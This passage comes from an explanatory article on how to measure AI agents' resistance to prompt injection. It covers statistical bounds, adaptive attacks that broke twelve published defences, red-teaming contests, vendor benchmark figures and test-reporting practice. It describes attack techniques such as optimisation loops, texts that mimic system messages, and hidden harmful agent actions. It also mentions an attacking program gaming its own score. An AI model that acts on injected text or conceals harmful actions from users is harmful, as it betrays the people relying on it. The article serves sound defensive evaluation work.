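The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a tester who wants to keep the attacker's chance of success below 5 per cent needs about 58 clean test attempts for every attempt the attacker might make.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. In 2026, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the "auto mode" of Claude Code. If these were 720 independent attempts on one system, the limit would be 0.42 per cent. But they average ten per scenario, and repeated attempts at one scenario may nearly always end the same way. If so, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, for which the limit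 is 4.1 per cent.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Researchers who study fuzzing have a related way to estimate how much a campaign has left undiscovered. Marcel Böhme, a software-testing researcher, compares a fuzzing campaign to an ecologist's survey of species. Each kind of program behaviour, such as a branch of the code, is a species, and each test is one observation. If *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once in *n* tests, the chance that the next test shows something new is about

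*f*₁ / *n*

Suppose 1,000 runs of the email assistant produce no successful attack, but 40 different sequences of tool calls each appear exactly once. The next run then has about a 4 per cent chance of producing a new sequence. In ordinary software, a first crash would itself be a new behaviour, so this figure is also an upper estimate of the residual risk, the chance that the next test finds a fault. It is a less reliable limit on an agent's failures, because a harmful run can use the same sequence of tools as a harmless one. The zero-failure limit for 1,000 runs is lower, at 0.3 per cent, but the 4 per cent figure still helps testers decide when to stop, because it shows that the campaign hasn't run out of new behaviour.

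A fuzzer that learns from feedback complicates the estimate because its mix of inputs changes during the campaign. Böhme and colleagues proposed corrections for this in 2021.

In experiments on several hundred open-source programs, published in 2020, Böhme and Brandon Falk also measured how many more machines it takes to find more faults. Twice as many machines find the same faults in about half the time. But finding each additional fault in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grows exponentially. The common faults appear first, leaving the rarer ones. If three faults occur on one input in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, each takes about ten times as many tests to find as the one before.

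If attackers had to search the same way testers do, an attacker with ten times the tester's budget would find only a few more faults.

### The attacker's texts are different

Both estimates assume that attackers draw their inputs from the same distribution as the tester. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the tester tries the text *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability that this text works. A clean campaign puts a limit on the average,

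*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

An attacker can ignore *q* and look for a text with a high *f*. Suppose one text in a million always works. A tester who picks 300 texts at random has a 99.97 per cent chance of missing every such text and reporting a rate below 1 per cent. An attacker who finds one will succeed on every attempt.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack by a security researcher named Rehberger that worked when the user simply asked for a summary of a web page. He ran three variants five times each, and they succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of runs, so at least nine of the 15 runs worked. That would be practically impossible if the true rate were 0.42 per cent. The product's version or settings may have differed from those in the Trajectory Labs test, but the simplest explanation is that Rehberger designed his attack for this product. He called his results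 representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, described auto mode as a convenience feature with a "best-effort" classifier behind it.

### Twelve defences, attacked one by one

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed and tuned against a particular defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue that most of the defences had faced only fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search programs with small budgets.

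Every attack in the study repeats the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the best and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers did this in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internals to calculate which tokens to replace. The researchers consider this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model writes a text, reads the system's response and a score, and tries again, five times in each session. It has 32 sessions for every test case, and training adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well.
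- **Search.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10, so that near misses count, and the program keeps good texts of different kinds to stop one early success from taking over.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest.

Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other 10 target prompt injection. The table gives the best result an automated attack achieved against each defence. Each rate is the share of test cases that the attack solved after a full search, not the share of single attempts that succeeded.

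| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify the text | Over 90% each |
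| PIGuard | Classifies the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95% |

AgentDojo's stock attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign had stopped 98 per cent of them. Like VeriGrey, the search found texts that presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task.

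The models trained on attacks mostly failed when a text imitated a message from the system. The attacker could see the classifiers' verdicts and confidence scores, and many of the texts that got past them looked like ordinary office instructions, as in the EchoLeak attack.

Attacks on MELON show how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. The defence is based on the assumption that an injected instruction will produce the same tool call whether or not the user's request is present. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave the attacking model the details of the defence, it began writing texts that had a different effect when the user's request was absent, and success rose to 95 per cent.

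The human contestants beat all 40 challenges, although nobody told them which defences they faced. On a subset of the challenges, they as a group succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69 per cent. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning program learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised its score, although the higher score was little evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

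The study's AgentDojo tests used only 80 cases, from three of the four environments. Readers can't rank the defences by their success rates, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. All 12 defences depend on a model resisting or recognising hostile text, so the study doesn't cover designs such as CaMeL, which fixes the agent's actions in advance. The study is a year old and did not test models released in 2026.

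### How much can the attacker spend?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, however hard it was to break. This follows a long tradition in cryptography. Designers there assume that the attacker knows the system, and they rely on calculations that no existing computer could finish. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer that kind of protection.

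A company choosing a defence still needs to know how much an attack costs. GCG, the gradient method, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of only 20 tokens. A provider would probably notice so many strange requests from one account. An attacker targeting a single mailbox also gets few attempts and little feedback, and can't see a filter's scores. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from pennies to thousands of pounds may be enough to protect a low-value target.

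But attackers can often practise on their own copy of the agent, where nobody is watching, and then reuse the text that worked. If a search costs £1,000 and the text it finds works on 1 per cent of 10,000 mailboxes, each success costs £10. So for a widely used product, it seems reasonable to assume that the attacker has a generous budget, but less reasonable to assume that they can tune a text to one known case.

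Google's tests are closer to this kind of mass attack. In the threat model of *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the attacker knows neither the private data in the conversation nor exactly what the user has said. The attacker wants one text, *x*, that works on average across many conversations:

*x** = argmax E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

Here *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private data and *M* is the model. *A* is 1 if the output contains a tool call that sends *d* to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacking program tunes the text *x* on invented conversations and secrets, and Google then tests it on different ones, so a text that works on only one example will do badly.

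Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks. As on AgentDojo, more capable models were sometimes easier to attack. Training Gemini on attacks made it harder to hijack without noticeably reducing its other abilities, but Google doesn't consider this training enough on its own. The tests covered only the model, not the additional protections in Google's products.

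### Attacks from people outside the laboratory

Governments have run adaptive tests too. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published tests of an AgentDojo agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. New attacks, which the institute developed with red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from its British counterpart, raised this to 81 per cent. When the institute repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. As with Best-of-N, repetition raised the success rate far less than it would have if the attempts had been independent.

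Public competitions bring in attackers with many more ideas. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge with the UK institute in 2025. The organisers reported 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or about 3 per cent, succeeded.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on a later competition with a harder goal. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user finding out, in scenarios that covered tool calling, coding and operating a computer. Concealment matters because a user who sees nothing wrong will accept the result, as the mailbox owner would after reading an accurate summary of the morning's post. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13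 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

These contests don't rely on a single tester's imagination, but the average success rate per attempt is hard to interpret. Contestants try bad ideas as well as good ones, and once they find a text that works, they may submit many versions of it. The rate therefore depends on the contest's rules and prizes as well as on the model.

### The figures developers publish in 2026

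Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its 2026 competitions. The benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds in a scenario. The Anthropic figures below come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan also publishes its own results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe the tracker.

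| Model | At least one success in 15 attacks | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

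GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with rates seven points apart, probably because the two companies used different attacks or settings, so only figures from the same publisher are safe to compare. In OpenAI's own figures, Astra still does much better than Sol on a set of 1,810 attacks, with Astra's safeguards switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as performing similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports.

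Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker's public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, although Nvidia's Nemotron had the worst injection result.

Fifteen attempts are few for a determined attacker. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent for 15. After 100 attempts, it would be about 13 per cent if every scenario were equally hard, or about 6 per cent if it followed the power law from Best-of-N. Both are rough extrapolations from rounded figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100.

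The newer benchmark also draws on a fixed collection of attacks. People found these attacks by adapting to the models in the competitions, but the attacks don't adapt to a model released later. VentureBeat reports an adaptive test of Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. On the fixed benchmark, 0.5 per cent of single attempts against the same model succeeded. The tasks were different, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

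An attacker's success rate also depends on the type of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A developer who read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk to an agent that operates a screen.

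Browser agents have improved since then. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to attack 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The result is strong, but the zero-failure limit for 129 independent scenarios still allows attacks to succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of similar ones.

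OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI trained it through self-play, rewarding it for finding attacks that work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77 per cent of its indirect attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra failed against 0.21 per cent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3 per cent, less than half of the 8.5 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark.

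One possible reason is that OpenAI also uses this kind of attacker to train its models, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular. OpenAI guarded against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. An outside benchmark provides the same safeguard for prompt injection, as long as its attacks don't later become training data.

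### What a test report should state

A single attack success rate is of little use to a developer who doesn't know how the tester got it. For the email assistant, a useful report might contain the following details, with made-up numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the tools and the design of the defence, and sees the assistant's actions but not the filter's scores; doesn't know what is in the mailbox |
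| Attempts | 50 goals with up to 100 attempts each; success per attempt, and per goal after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Budget | £2,000 of model calls and 40 hours' work by two people who did not build the defence |
| Oracle | Failure if any message reaches the attacker; a person reads every flagged run and a sample of the others |
| Task success | 100 ordinary tasks, with and without the defence, and again under attack |

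A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, because the design of a popular product seldom stays secret. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers these details and making it easy for outsiders to attack the system. If the defence depends on keeping something secret, such as a random marker, the report should disclose this and include a test of what happens when the attacker learns the secret.

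The success rate per goal, reported at several attempt counts, is more useful than either rate alone because it shows whether further attempts still raise the rate. The timing of successes within the test budget helps show this too. If most came in the last few hours, a longer test would probably have found more. The report should also count scenarios separately from attempts, so that readers don't mistake ten tries at one scenario for ten independent tests.

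Changing the oracle can change the result even within one study. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attack earned points only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. They counted every attack that achieved the attacker's goal in their published totals. This looser rule is better for measuring damage, but the contest's rule is closer to what a hidden attack requires.

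Finally, developers need to measure task success and attack success rate on the same version of the system, with the same safeguards. Otherwise they could publish security results from a strict setting alongside usefulness results from a lenient one.
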